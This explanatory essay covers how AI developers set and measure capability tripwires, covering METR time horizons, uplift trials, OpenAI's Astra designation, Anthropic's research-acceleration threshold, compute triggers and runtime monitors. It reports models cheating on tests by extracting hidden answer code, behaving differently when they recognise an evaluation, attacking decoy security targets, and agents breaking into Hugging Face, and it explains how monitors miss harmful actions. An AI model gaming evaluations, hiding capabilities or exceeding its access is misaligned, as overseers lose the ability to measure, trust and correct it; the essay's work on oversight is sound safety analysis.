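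Weak *elicitation*, meaning that testers fail to draw out a model's full ability, also biases test scores downward. If a model could solve 80% of the tasks but refuses to attempt 30% of them, it may score only 56%. A determined attacker might find a way around the refusals. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, METR (2026) therefore had access to a "railfree" version as well as the final one. OpenAI also supplied the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up the software it works through.

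The model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which makes good behaviour hard to interpret. METR observed that Sol had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. OpenAI set up decoy targets to test whether its models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests, while its successor, Astra, never did. OpenAI treats this as evidence that Astra is better aligned, which may be right, but Astra would also have left the decoys alone if it had recognised them. METR warned that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they could have learned to evade detection.

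The estimate also depends on how cheating is scored. Sol exploited faults in METR's tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. On one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270, both outside that interval. The intervals cover random error under one scoring method, but not the choice of method.

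METR considered none of the three figures robust. It reasonably concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. But a developer that had promised to act at a threshold of 24 hours would have had no agreed number to compare with it.

The method of calculation can change too. In March 2026 METR made a correction that lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Aigazine had reported 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, and by April the figure was 12. The model would have crossed a 13-hour tripwire and then fallen back below it without any change in its capabilities.

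Other errors make models look more capable than they are. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that METR's tasks allow automatic scoring, rarely punish mistakes and involve no other agents, unlike much real work. He also criticises the small, biased group of people whose times METR used for comparison. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than the charts suggest. These errors don't reliably cancel out weak elicitation. They also matter less for some threats, since finding a software flaw is closer to METR's tasks than managing a project is.

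### What a biology trial can settle

Another way to measure uplift is to compare people who are given an AI model with people who aren't. Hong and colleagues did this in a randomised trial with 153 novices, using AI models from mid-2025. They estimated that AI made the novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anything from a slight hindrance to a large help.

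The table compares this result with four possible limits. It assumes that the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a ratio scale.

| Uplift at the limit | Chance that the true uplift is higher | Estimate passes the limit | Interval includes the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 68% | Yes | Yes |
| 1.5 | 41% | No | Yes |
| 2 | 13% | No | Yes |
| 3 | 1% | No | No |

The trial comes close to ruling out a threefold uplift on such tasks, but it can't show whether uplift exceeds 1.2, 1.5 or 2. If the estimate stayed at 1.4 and all the uncertainty shrank as the number of participants grew, a trial would need about 480 novices to exclude an uplift of 2, and nearly 13,000 to exclude 1.5. A developer that wants to base a tripwire on a trial should calculate how many participants it needs before choosing the limit.

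Even a larger trial would measure success at laboratory tasks rather than at an attack. Modest help with each of an attack's many steps can multiply into a large overall effect, but one step that AI doesn't help with can hold back the whole attempt. The trial also used mid-2025 models, which are far behind those of late 2026, so it can't show that a current model is below any of these limits.

### Three rules for an uncertain result

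A developer can act when its estimate of a model's capability passes the limit, when the interval around that estimate reaches the limit, or when it can't rule out that the model has passed the limit.

If the error is symmetrical, an estimate at the limit means a 50% chance that the model has passed it. Under the cost-loss rule, waiting until then makes sense only if acting costs half the loss it would avoid. The estimate rule also ignores how reliable the test is, so an estimate of 1.4 counts the same whether the trial had 30 people or 3,000.

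Under the interval rule, the developer acts when the upper end of the 95% interval reaches the limit, which means there is about a 2.5% chance that the true value is above it. The rule therefore suits cases where the potential loss is about 40 times the burden of acting. It works like a guard band of two standard deviations. A noisy test triggers the rule sooner, which gives the developer a reason to pay for better tests. But a developer can also avoid triggering it with a narrow interval around the wrong number. With a 41-hour limit, Sol would not trigger the rule if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, but would if METR discarded them.

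The "cannot rule out" rule can account for errors that the interval omits, including weak elicitation, tests at their ceiling and disputes about scoring, but it sets no fixed probability. If testers try 60 times to get a working exploit from a model and fail every time, the model's true success rate could still be about 5%. They would need about 300 failures in a row to bring that down to 1%, and even then the result would apply only to their way of prompting the model. Since no test can rule out a danger completely, the developer has to specify in advance how small the remaining chance must be and what evidence would show it. Otherwise, the developer could use the rule to justify acting on almost every model or on none.

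### How OpenAI handled Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model that it later launched as GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had concluded this the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. Before it knew whether Astra had passed the Critical threshold, OpenAI restricted the model's access to networks and tools, monitored all its agentic work for risky actions, and paused internal activities that didn't meet the stricter security rules. OpenAI compared this with June 2025, when it had strengthened safeguards as its models approached the High level for biology.

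The evidence became stronger over the next three weeks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training (contamination), so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and in the process found and used two unreported flaws. Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer, and it gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary account.

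On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model. The evidence matches the stated limit more directly than a percentage score would, because Astra had found unknown flaws and built working attacks. OpenAI also tested it with the access given to approved defenders rather than with the default restrictions. But the published examples involve a browser and an operating system, while the limit requires "many" critical systems and flaws of "all severity levels", so the designation took judgement. A stricter reader could have asked for more systems, which would have delayed the decision.

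The "cannot rule out" rule brought in the stricter controls 25 days before the designation. The August alert was correct, but one correct alert can't show how many false alarms the rule would cause across other models. Not all of the delay can be attributed to the tripwire, either. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI afterwards paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and held back a large training run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the incident and the early evidence on Astra as reasons for stronger safeguards.

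OpenAI released the model despite its Critical designation because it judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough. At first, it limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the extra computing needed for monitoring at about 20%. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could mistakenly slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

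### Anthropic's weapons and research limits

Anthropic has sometimes applied safeguards without deciding that a model has passed the matching threshold. In 2025 it activated stricter ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 while still unsure whether the model needed them, according to gentic.news. In 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5 had reached the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2, and introduced protective measures for both.

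Anthropic's negative findings on CB-2 depend heavily on expert judgement. hugobowne's *Overview*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, lists weak open-ended scientific reasoning and poor judgement about which hypotheses to pursue among the reasons for that model's result. Anthropic later ran human and automated tests on Claude Mythos 5.1 and concluded that the model could not replace the highly specialised expertise needed for a novel weapon. In a review of the public evidence, MCNAIR notes that the assessment depends heavily on tests that need a lot of human work. Such tests are closer to Karnofsky's limit evals than a question-and-answer benchmark is, but they are slow and hard for outsiders to repeat.

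A version of Mythos 5.1 trained to be helpful without the usual refusals scored within the range linked to Anthropic's threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to be at its ceiling and used simulated people as targets. Those are equally good reasons not to place the model above the threshold or below it, so a "cannot rule out" rule would have called for action.

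Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows that a numerical estimate can be close to a limit without settling whether it has been crossed. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

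METR then examined data up to October and estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The estimate is below 2 but the interval includes 2, so the decision depends on how the rule treats uncertainty. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR cautioned the acceleration may apply only to well-specified tasks.

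The limit also requires that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had measured an acceleration of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where it placed the start, but it attributed this to human research and judged that the threshold had not been crossed. METR now thinks AI is responsible for about 80% of the speed-up, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Outsiders can't check that figure properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

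Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 9 November Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The next day it told American regulators that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to act on a doubling that it observes or expects. Like a flood forecast, an expected doubling gives earlier warning but has a larger error. Unlike flood forecasters, who publish the river level they expect, Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

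### How readily should a tripwire go off?

The case for precaution is strongest where a test can miss danger. A dangerous model can look safe if testers fail to draw out its full abilities, if it recognises that it is being tested, or if the test is too easy to measure how capable it is. A confidence interval doesn't account for these errors. gentic.news argues that the gap in measurement biases decisions towards "not crossed", and suggests intermediate warning levels. A false alarm is also easier to correct than a missed danger, because a developer can lift an unnecessary restriction within days but can't undo an attack.

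One argument against a "cannot rule out" rule is that it can produce many false alerts. Suppose 2 of 20 new models have passed a limit, and the rule flags both along with 8 harmless ones. Then 80% of the alerts are false. By the cost-loss rule, acting on every alert is still better than never acting if a response costs less than a fifth of the loss it avoids. Extra monitoring probably meets that condition, but withholding a useful model for months might not, particularly if defenders need it to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them.

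Frequent alerts can also give a developer a reason to weaken the rule that triggers them. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, adopted in February 2026, places less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to hugobowne in *Section 2*. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reproduces criticisms by Nathan Calvin, who faults the same version for abandoning commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally when the company can't provide enough assurance about risk. This doesn't show that false alarms caused the changes. But unlike a river authority, which can't relax the height of an embankment, a developer that writes its own rules can relax them when they become burdensome.

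Much of the disagreement disappears if each action has its own threshold, as Dale and Wicks recommend for floods. In an invented example with an avoidable loss of 100, monitoring that costs 1 is justified when the chance of that loss reaches 1%, a limited release that costs 10 at 10%, and a halt to development that costs 50 at 50%. OpenAI's response to Astra roughly followed this pattern, with tighter controls at "cannot rule out" and restricted access after the designation. A developer's private costs may differ greatly from the public's, so the developer shouldn't choose the actual figures alone.

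### Changes since October 2026

Both companies' rules are still changing. OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August. In November it described a process that requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also mentions new *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and cites GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company has held back. Inconclusive evidence would hold a model back under this approach, because the developer has to show that the model is safe before proceeding.

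Anthropic is considering a change to its policy to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. Co-founder Sam McCandlish also promised a report on where the company stands relative to its own policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

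OpenAI's leaders have proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Whenever a model was about to pass a limit, the company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they would base these limits on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other tests. Perplexity has little noise because a developer can average it over millions of words. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and that they miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's values, because they come from the company's internal code. OpenAI wants the criteria for the first limit to focus on whether people can still monitor what the model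 is doing, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

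## Keeping AI tripwires ahead of fast progress

An AI test score goes out of date, like a river reading. A finished model changes little, but the developer's next model will be more capable. Until someone tests that model, the last score is the best guide to what the developer has. Abilities also keep growing while the developer builds safeguards. For both reasons, a tripwire has to go off well below the limit.

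### How far below the limit

The doubling formula used for floods gives the distance. Suppose a developer wants stronger safeguards in place before its models reach a time horizon of 40 hours. The horizon doubles every four months, the last test is three months old, and the safeguards take two months to build. The total delay is five months, or 1.25 doublings:

trigger = limit × 2^(−5/4) = 42% of the limit

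That is about 17 hours. If the last test gave 17 hours or more, the developer should start on the safeguards today.

METR's data from January 2026 gave a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024 and 131 days for models since 2023. The table shows the trigger as a share of the limit, with two months allowed for safeguards.

| Doubling time | Test done today | Test three months old | Test six months old |
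|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 62% | 31% | 15% |
| Four months | 71% | 42% | 25% |
| 131 days | 72% | 45% | 28% |

Building the safeguards in advance helps as much as testing more often. With a three-month-old test and a four-month doubling time, having safeguards ready to switch on raises the trigger from 42% to 59%. A low trigger also may still be within the range the test can measure. METR's current tasks are unreliable above 16 hours, so they can show whether a model has reached 12 hours but not whether it has reached 40.

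### When the growth rate is wrong

METR's two doubling times, 131 days and 89 days, come from the same data and differ only in the starting year. If the developer assumes the longer one and the shorter one is correct, its models pass the limit 49 days before the safeguards are ready. By then, the models are 46% over the limit.

The developer can use the fastest plausible growth rate, or it can treat growth as uncertain. Suppose it expects 0.25 doublings a month, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Over five months, it would expect 1.25 doublings, with a standard deviation of 0.25. To keep the chance of passing the limit at 10%, it needs a margin of 1.25 + 1.28 × 0.25, or 1.57 doublings, which lowers the trigger from 42% to 34% of the limit. The test also has error, and METR's intervals imply a standard deviation of about one doubling. Combining the two errors by root sum of squares gives a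 margin of 2.57 doublings and a trigger of 17%. In this example, a better test would reduce the margin far more than a better growth estimate would.

These figures assume that the trend holds, and it may not. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated in late 2025 that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling about every eight months. It later shortened that estimate, and by May 2026 the newest models were ahead of the trend. With an eight-month doubling time, the developer's trigger would be 65% of the limit. If abilities were actually doubling every four months, the models would already be 54% over the limit when the safeguards arrived. An interval fitted to the old data wouldn't account for such a change in the trend, because it only measures scatter around the old one.

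### Early-warning tests

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a margin of this kind. Its limits, called Critical Capability Levels, are the abilities at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Staff run *early warning evaluations* to judge how close a model is to each level, and each level has an *alert threshold* meant to trigger when a model might reach the level before the next full assessment. The company calls the distance between the threshold and the level a "safety buffer" and may test more often or move the thresholds if progress makes the buffer too small.

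The framework doesn't specify the buffer's size or a growth rate, so outsiders can't check whether the buffer is large enough. It also lets the company respond to an alert by changing the alert threshold, provided that the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. Changing the threshold is reasonable if the test turned out to be too easy, but the company could also do it to get rid of an unwelcome alert. Outsiders couldn't tell which had happened without a published record of each change and the reason for it.

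Google DeepMind carries out a full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model. Later versions need another only if they are materially more capable and the gain could undermine the reasons for accepting the earlier model's risk. Staff compare each new version with the last fully assessed one, not with the version just before it, because small gains compound. Five updates that each add 15% double a model's ability, though each would look small on its own.

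Since April 2026 the framework has also had Tracked Capability Levels, which are set lower, for significant but less severe risks. They cover weapons of mass destruction, AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend). They give the company more chances to notice a model approaching a critical level, but the framework defines alert thresholds only for the critical levels.

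### Precursory capabilities

Another way to get a warning is to look for the skills that a dangerous ability depends on. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, calls these *precursory capabilities*. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025) describes them as "but for" skills, without which a model could not do the dangerous thing. A developer would order them from basic skills to those closest to catastrophe and attach a safeguard to each. The last ones before the limit would serve as "penultimate redlines".

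As with other easy tests, a fail is more informative than a pass. The warning time is the gap between the precursor and the full ability, and nobody knows how long it will be. A new model could acquire the last three skills at once, or it might find a route that doesn't need the missing skill.

Pistillo wants standards bodies to agree on a common list, so that every company tests for the same things and outsiders can check the results. He acknowledges the objection that AI abilities are too poorly understood, and change too fast, for such a list. An international standard usually takes about three years, which at a four-month doubling time is nine doublings, or roughly a 500-fold increase. He suggests that developers work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, starting with the skills they already agree on and leaving formal standards for later. Apollo Research's *Precursory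 Capabilities* (2025) adds that developers should tell government AI institutes about a precursor as soon as they find it, before release, and that the institutes should alert one another. This would shorten the delay even if the list were incomplete.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) already used a precursor, treating the ability to do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours as a checkpoint on the way to automated AI research. A model that couldn't do these tasks could not have reached either of the policy's limits for AI research, so Anthropic didn't need to test it further. Once a model could do them, Anthropic would begin testing for the limits themselves and aim to have stronger security nearly in place.

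The checkpoint didn't stay useful for long. METR's corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours. That month Anthropic judged that the model had not reached the lower of the two limits, full automation of an entry-level researcher's work. But according to the company's policy history (Anthropic, 2026), ruling out that limit with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it wanted. Anthropic promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had reached the limit. A developer needs to set a new precursor before models pass the current one, or it will again have to argue about whether a model has reached the limit itself.

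### How often to retest

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required tests every three months. In its review a year later, the company reported that one round had finished three days late because staff were improving how they drew out the model's abilities. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests.

If abilities double every four months, they grow by a factor of 1.7 in three extra months. A rushed test would have to understate a model's ability by about 40% to cause an equally large error. Weak elicitation can do that, so the three-month extension was defensible, but only if the trigger was lowered to compensate. The old policy had also called for a sixfold buffer in scale. Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one domain weren't designed to establish that buffer, and that its methods couldn't predict one with confidence. It had relied on rough predictions, which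 it considered safe while abilities were improving smoothly.

The 2025 policy counted growth as well as time. A full round of tests was due when either of these had happened since the last one:

- a fourfold increase in *effective compute*, meaning that the new model's results matched what the older model would have achieved with four times the training computation
- six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements in getting results from a model

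Anthropic used calendar time for the second condition because it had no good measure of those improvements. Ideally, testing and the decision that followed would take about a month. If the company couldn't show that a model was far enough below a limit, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. If a model was only just below the limit, the company could run the next tests before a fourfold increase.

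An interval based on effective compute has an advantage over a fixed six-month interval because it shortens automatically when progress speeds up. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a fourfold increase takes 7.6 months. If progress doubles in speed, it takes 3.8 months. With a six-month interval, a month for testing and two months for safeguards, the trigger must be set at 21% of the limit if abilities double every four months.

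The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, replaces these conditions with a schedule for publishing Risk Reports. A report is due every three to six months, and its information can be up to 30 days old at publication. The public's overall picture could therefore be seven months old just before the next report. If abilities double every four months, they would grow 3.4-fold in that time.

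Two other requirements reduce that gap. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. For models used only inside the company, it has 30 days to publish one after determining that a model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. This deadline doesn't limit how long the company can take to make that determination.

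### Training compute as a trigger

A developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will use before it starts, so a trigger based on compute, unlike a test of the model, can go off before the model exists. The European Union's AI Act sets such a trigger at 10^25 operations. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that poses systemic risk, and it places extra duties on the developer. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will.

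The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 describe two ways to estimate the total. One is to multiply the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. For example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, pass the threshold in 29 days. The other is based on the model's design:

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

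Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it is trained on. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

The guidelines accept an estimate that the developer believes is within 30% of the true figure. If the estimate is 8 × 10^24, the true total could be 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. A developer that wanted to be sure of notifying would put a guard band below the threshold and notify from about 7.7 × 10^24. Few other AI triggers have an error this small or this easy to state.

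The link between compute and danger keeps changing because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 4.5 to 14.3 months (95% interval). Over two years, it would fall by a factor of somewhere between 3 and 40. A threshold meant to mark one level of ability would have to fall by the same factor, and nobody knows where in that range the factor lies.

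Training compute also leaves out improvements made after training. A model can do better with more time to reason, better tools or better instructions, none of which changes the training total. The total also doesn't distinguish a model that is good at biology from one that is good at chess. Effective compute corrects for more efficient training, but measuring it requires the developer to test the model, so it lacks the main advantage of counting operations.

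Still, raw compute works well as a first filter, like Cazares's cheap cargo scanner. It is very easy to check, and a model can't lower the figure by refusing to answer or by recognising a test. A low threshold sends harmless models for a closer look, which is a modest burden if that involves only a notification and some testing, but such a threshold would be a poor basis for a ban. The AI Act accounts for some of these weaknesses by letting the Commission change the threshold, designate models below it, and consider a developer's argument that a model above it isn't dangerous.

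### Triggers on the pace of progress

All these margins depend on the growth rate, so it makes sense to monitor that too. Anthropic's limit for AI research is a doubled rate of progress, which it defines as one year's progress equal to two years' at the earlier pace. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, the limit is 81-fold growth in a year, not 18-fold. The earlier pace is the fastest extended progress the company has seen without significant help from AI, over at least three generations of models. Doubling the researchers' productivity wouldn't be enough, because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. Anthropic clarified this in April 2026 after readers pointed out that the earlier wording could refer to either productivity or progress.

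A rate is harder to measure than a level. Suppose abilities normally double every eight months, or 0.125 doublings a month, and the limit is twice that, 0.25. If each test score has an error of half a doubling, a rate calculated from two models six months apart has an error of 0.12 doublings a month, which is almost as large as the gap between normal progress and the limit. Waiting a year halves the error, but by then abilities growing at the limit will have doubled three times instead of one and a half. The true error may be smaller, because two models tested on the same tasks share some errors, which cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. Including more models also reduces the error.

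Anthropic would defend the limit by saying that it covers the danger that undermines every other safeguard, and that the company can act on an expected doubling without waiting for proof, as it did in November 2026. Days earlier, Zinner had quoted the company's statement in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The weakness is still that the cause of a doubling is hard to establish. Sam McCandlish wrote in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat that AI is speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much".

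#### Research led by Claude

Anthropic also publishes an index of the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The 26% figure appears in complaints by Nathan Calvin that thezvi reproduces. The index should move before the pace of progress does, because AI has to take over research before that research can speed anything up. It also needs no baseline from the years before AI helped.

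A share can't keep doubling past 100%, so its odds are a better guide. The odds rose from about 1:99 to 26:74 in six months, a 35-fold increase, which is a doubling every five weeks. If the total delay were five months, the company would have to set the trigger at a share of about 5% to act before Claude led half of its research. That estimate extrapolates from only two points. The index is also limited because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and because a model could lead many routine projects without affecting the important ones. The July policy predates the index and attaches no action to it. The index would be better used as a reason to test sooner than as a reason to stop.

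#### OpenAI's fivefold limit

OpenAI set a higher threshold for self-improvement in the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which it is now rewriting. A model reaches the Critical level if it can act as a superhuman research scientist, or if AI lets the company produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months.

Critics object that this is too late. If "several months" means six, OpenAI would have made two and a half years of progress at the 2024 pace before the condition was met. The requirement works like an on-delay, which is harmful when the danger keeps doubling. Critics also point out that OpenAI hasn't defined a generation, and that a fivefold acceleration over a few months might be within measurement error. They cite Epoch AI's interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

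That interval is weaker support than it seems. Its ends differ by a factor of about three, so a fivefold acceleration would fall outside it, while a twofold one might not. On this evidence, the objection weakens Anthropic's limit more than OpenAI's. But Epoch's estimate uses years of data, and a few months of data would give a much wider interval. OpenAI also hasn't defined a generation, so it could pick the comparison that suited it.

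The case for a high limit is that it rarely produces false alarms, which matters because OpenAI promised to halt training at the Critical level until it had adequate safeguards. The framework also has a lower level, High, that calls for less drastic action. Once the company has defined a generation, it can measure the time between generations from calendar dates.

One proposed replacement is to halt when METR's 50% time horizon reaches two months of human work, roughly 330 hours, with an independent body making the decision. This is far more specific than OpenAI's wording. But with a five-month delay and a four-month doubling time, the trigger would have to be set at about 140 hours to halt by 330, and METR's current tasks can't measure anywhere near that far. An independent body would help with conflicts of interest, but it would still need longer tasks.

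#### What happens after the alert

Passing Anthropic's limit creates fewer fixed obligations than the word "tripwire" suggests. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its public safety roadmap but says they are not hard commitments. The policy does require an outside review of any Risk Report that covers models past this limit and has significant redactions. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic had activated part of the policy by 19 November. It adds that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

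Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company then voluntarily postponed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. If abilities double every four months and delaying the next model really does delay their growth, six weeks would raise the trigger in the opening example from 42% to 54% of the limit. Amodei also wants a law requiring companies to assess risks before training a new frontier model. Such an assessment would have to rely on forecasts, but it would give the developer the whole training period to prepare safeguards.

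## Alarms on AI systems in use

Tests before release estimate what a model can do, but a developer also needs to know what the model does in use. The developer can run a *monitor*, a program, often another AI model, that reads each conversation or each action of an AI agent and scores how suspicious it looks. The true state is whether the action is harmful, the indicator is the score, and a trigger on the score determines whether the system blocks the action, pauses the agent or sends the case to a person.

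A developer can set several triggers, each with a stronger response than the last. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists responses that range from restricting one user to shutting the model down, with capping usage and removing a feature in between. It recommends that developers decide before an incident which triggers lead to which response and who has the authority to order it.

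### Ten thousand false alerts a day

Suppose a company's agents take 10 million actions a day, 10 of which are harmful. A monitor detects 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, which is its false alarm rate. Each day it flags 9 or 10 harmful actions and about 10,000 harmless ones. Only about one alert in 1,000 is real because only one action in a million is harmful. If a person needs five minutes to check an alert, checking them all takes 833 hours, or a working day for 104 people. For half of the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million.

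An alert with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right can still justify an automatic response. Under the cost-loss rule, blocking the action makes sense if the disruption it causes is less than a thousandth of the loss it would avoid. A block may meet that test when the agent can ask for permission and carry on, but closing a customer's account rarely does. Stronger responses need a higher trigger. If only 1 in 100,000 harmless actions and 60% of harmful ones score above a second trigger, it produces about 100 false alerts and 6 true ones each day. Each alert then has about a 6% chance of being real, which could justify pausing the agent until someone has looked at the case.

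### A second monitor

As with Cazares's cargo scanners, the company can use a second, more expensive monitor to check only what the first one flags. If the second monitor has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first one's, it passes on 10 of the 10,000 false alerts (0.1%) and about 9 of the true ones (95%). Nearly half of the remaining alerts are real, but the second monitor misses about one harmful action every two days that the first one caught.

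But the 10,000 harmless actions the second monitor checks are the ones the first monitor rated most suspicious, and the second will rate many of them suspicious for the same reason. For example, both may flag a security engineer testing her own company's network, because her actions look much like an attacker's. The table shows how quickly the benefit shrinks as the second monitor repeats more of the first one's false alerts.

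| Share of false alerts the second monitor repeats | False alerts left | True alerts left | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent errors) | 10 | 9 | 47% |
| 1% | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 9 | 0.2% |

A repeat rate of 10% corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.1 between the two monitors' false alarms, but it leaves a hundred times as many false alerts as you would expect from multiplying their false-alarm rates. The company can measure the repeat rate by running the second monitor on a few hundred alerts that people have already judged false.

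A second monitor reduces misses less if it shares blind spots with the first, as with duplicate sensors in a plant. Two monitors built from the same model or trained on the same examples are likely to share blind spots. A monitor that reads the agent's text and one that checks network traffic probably share fewer.

The same problem arises inside a single monitor that counts weak warning signs. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, Pollanen (2025) considers a system that checks people for 1,000 signs and flags anyone who shows at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of showing each sign, and so shows five on average. If the signs are independent, the system flags about 226 residents of a city of a million innocent people, even though the chance of one person matching 15 signs named in advance is about 3 in 10^35. If the signs came in pairs that always appeared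 together, the average would still be five, but the false alerts would rise to about 4,200.

### Setting the trigger from harmless traffic

Real attacks are too rare to show where the trigger should go, so a developer can choose a false alarm rate instead, as the flood office did. The developer scores a sample of harmless actions and sets the trigger at the score that 0.1% of them reach. The accuracy of this method depends on how many of the sampled actions score above the trigger. The table gives the 95% range for the actual false alarm rate and the corresponding number of false alerts in 10 million actions.

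| Harmless examples | Number at or above the trigger | Real false alarm rate | False alerts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.003% to 0.37% | 250 to 37,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.05% to 0.17% | 4,800 to 17,000 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.08% to 0.12% | 8,100 to 12,000 |

With 1,000 examples, the trigger depends on a single score, so the developer can't tell whether it needs one reviewer or hundreds. Estimating the false-alarm rate to within 20% takes about 100,000 examples. Checking an existing trigger takes fewer. If 3,000 fresh harmless actions raise no alert, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%.

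These figures apply only if the examples are independent. If 100,000 actions come from 500 long sessions, one odd session can put 200 similar scores near the top, and the sample is much less informative than 100,000 independent actions would be. Sampling one action per session avoids this. The sample also needs the same mix of users, languages and tasks as the live traffic.

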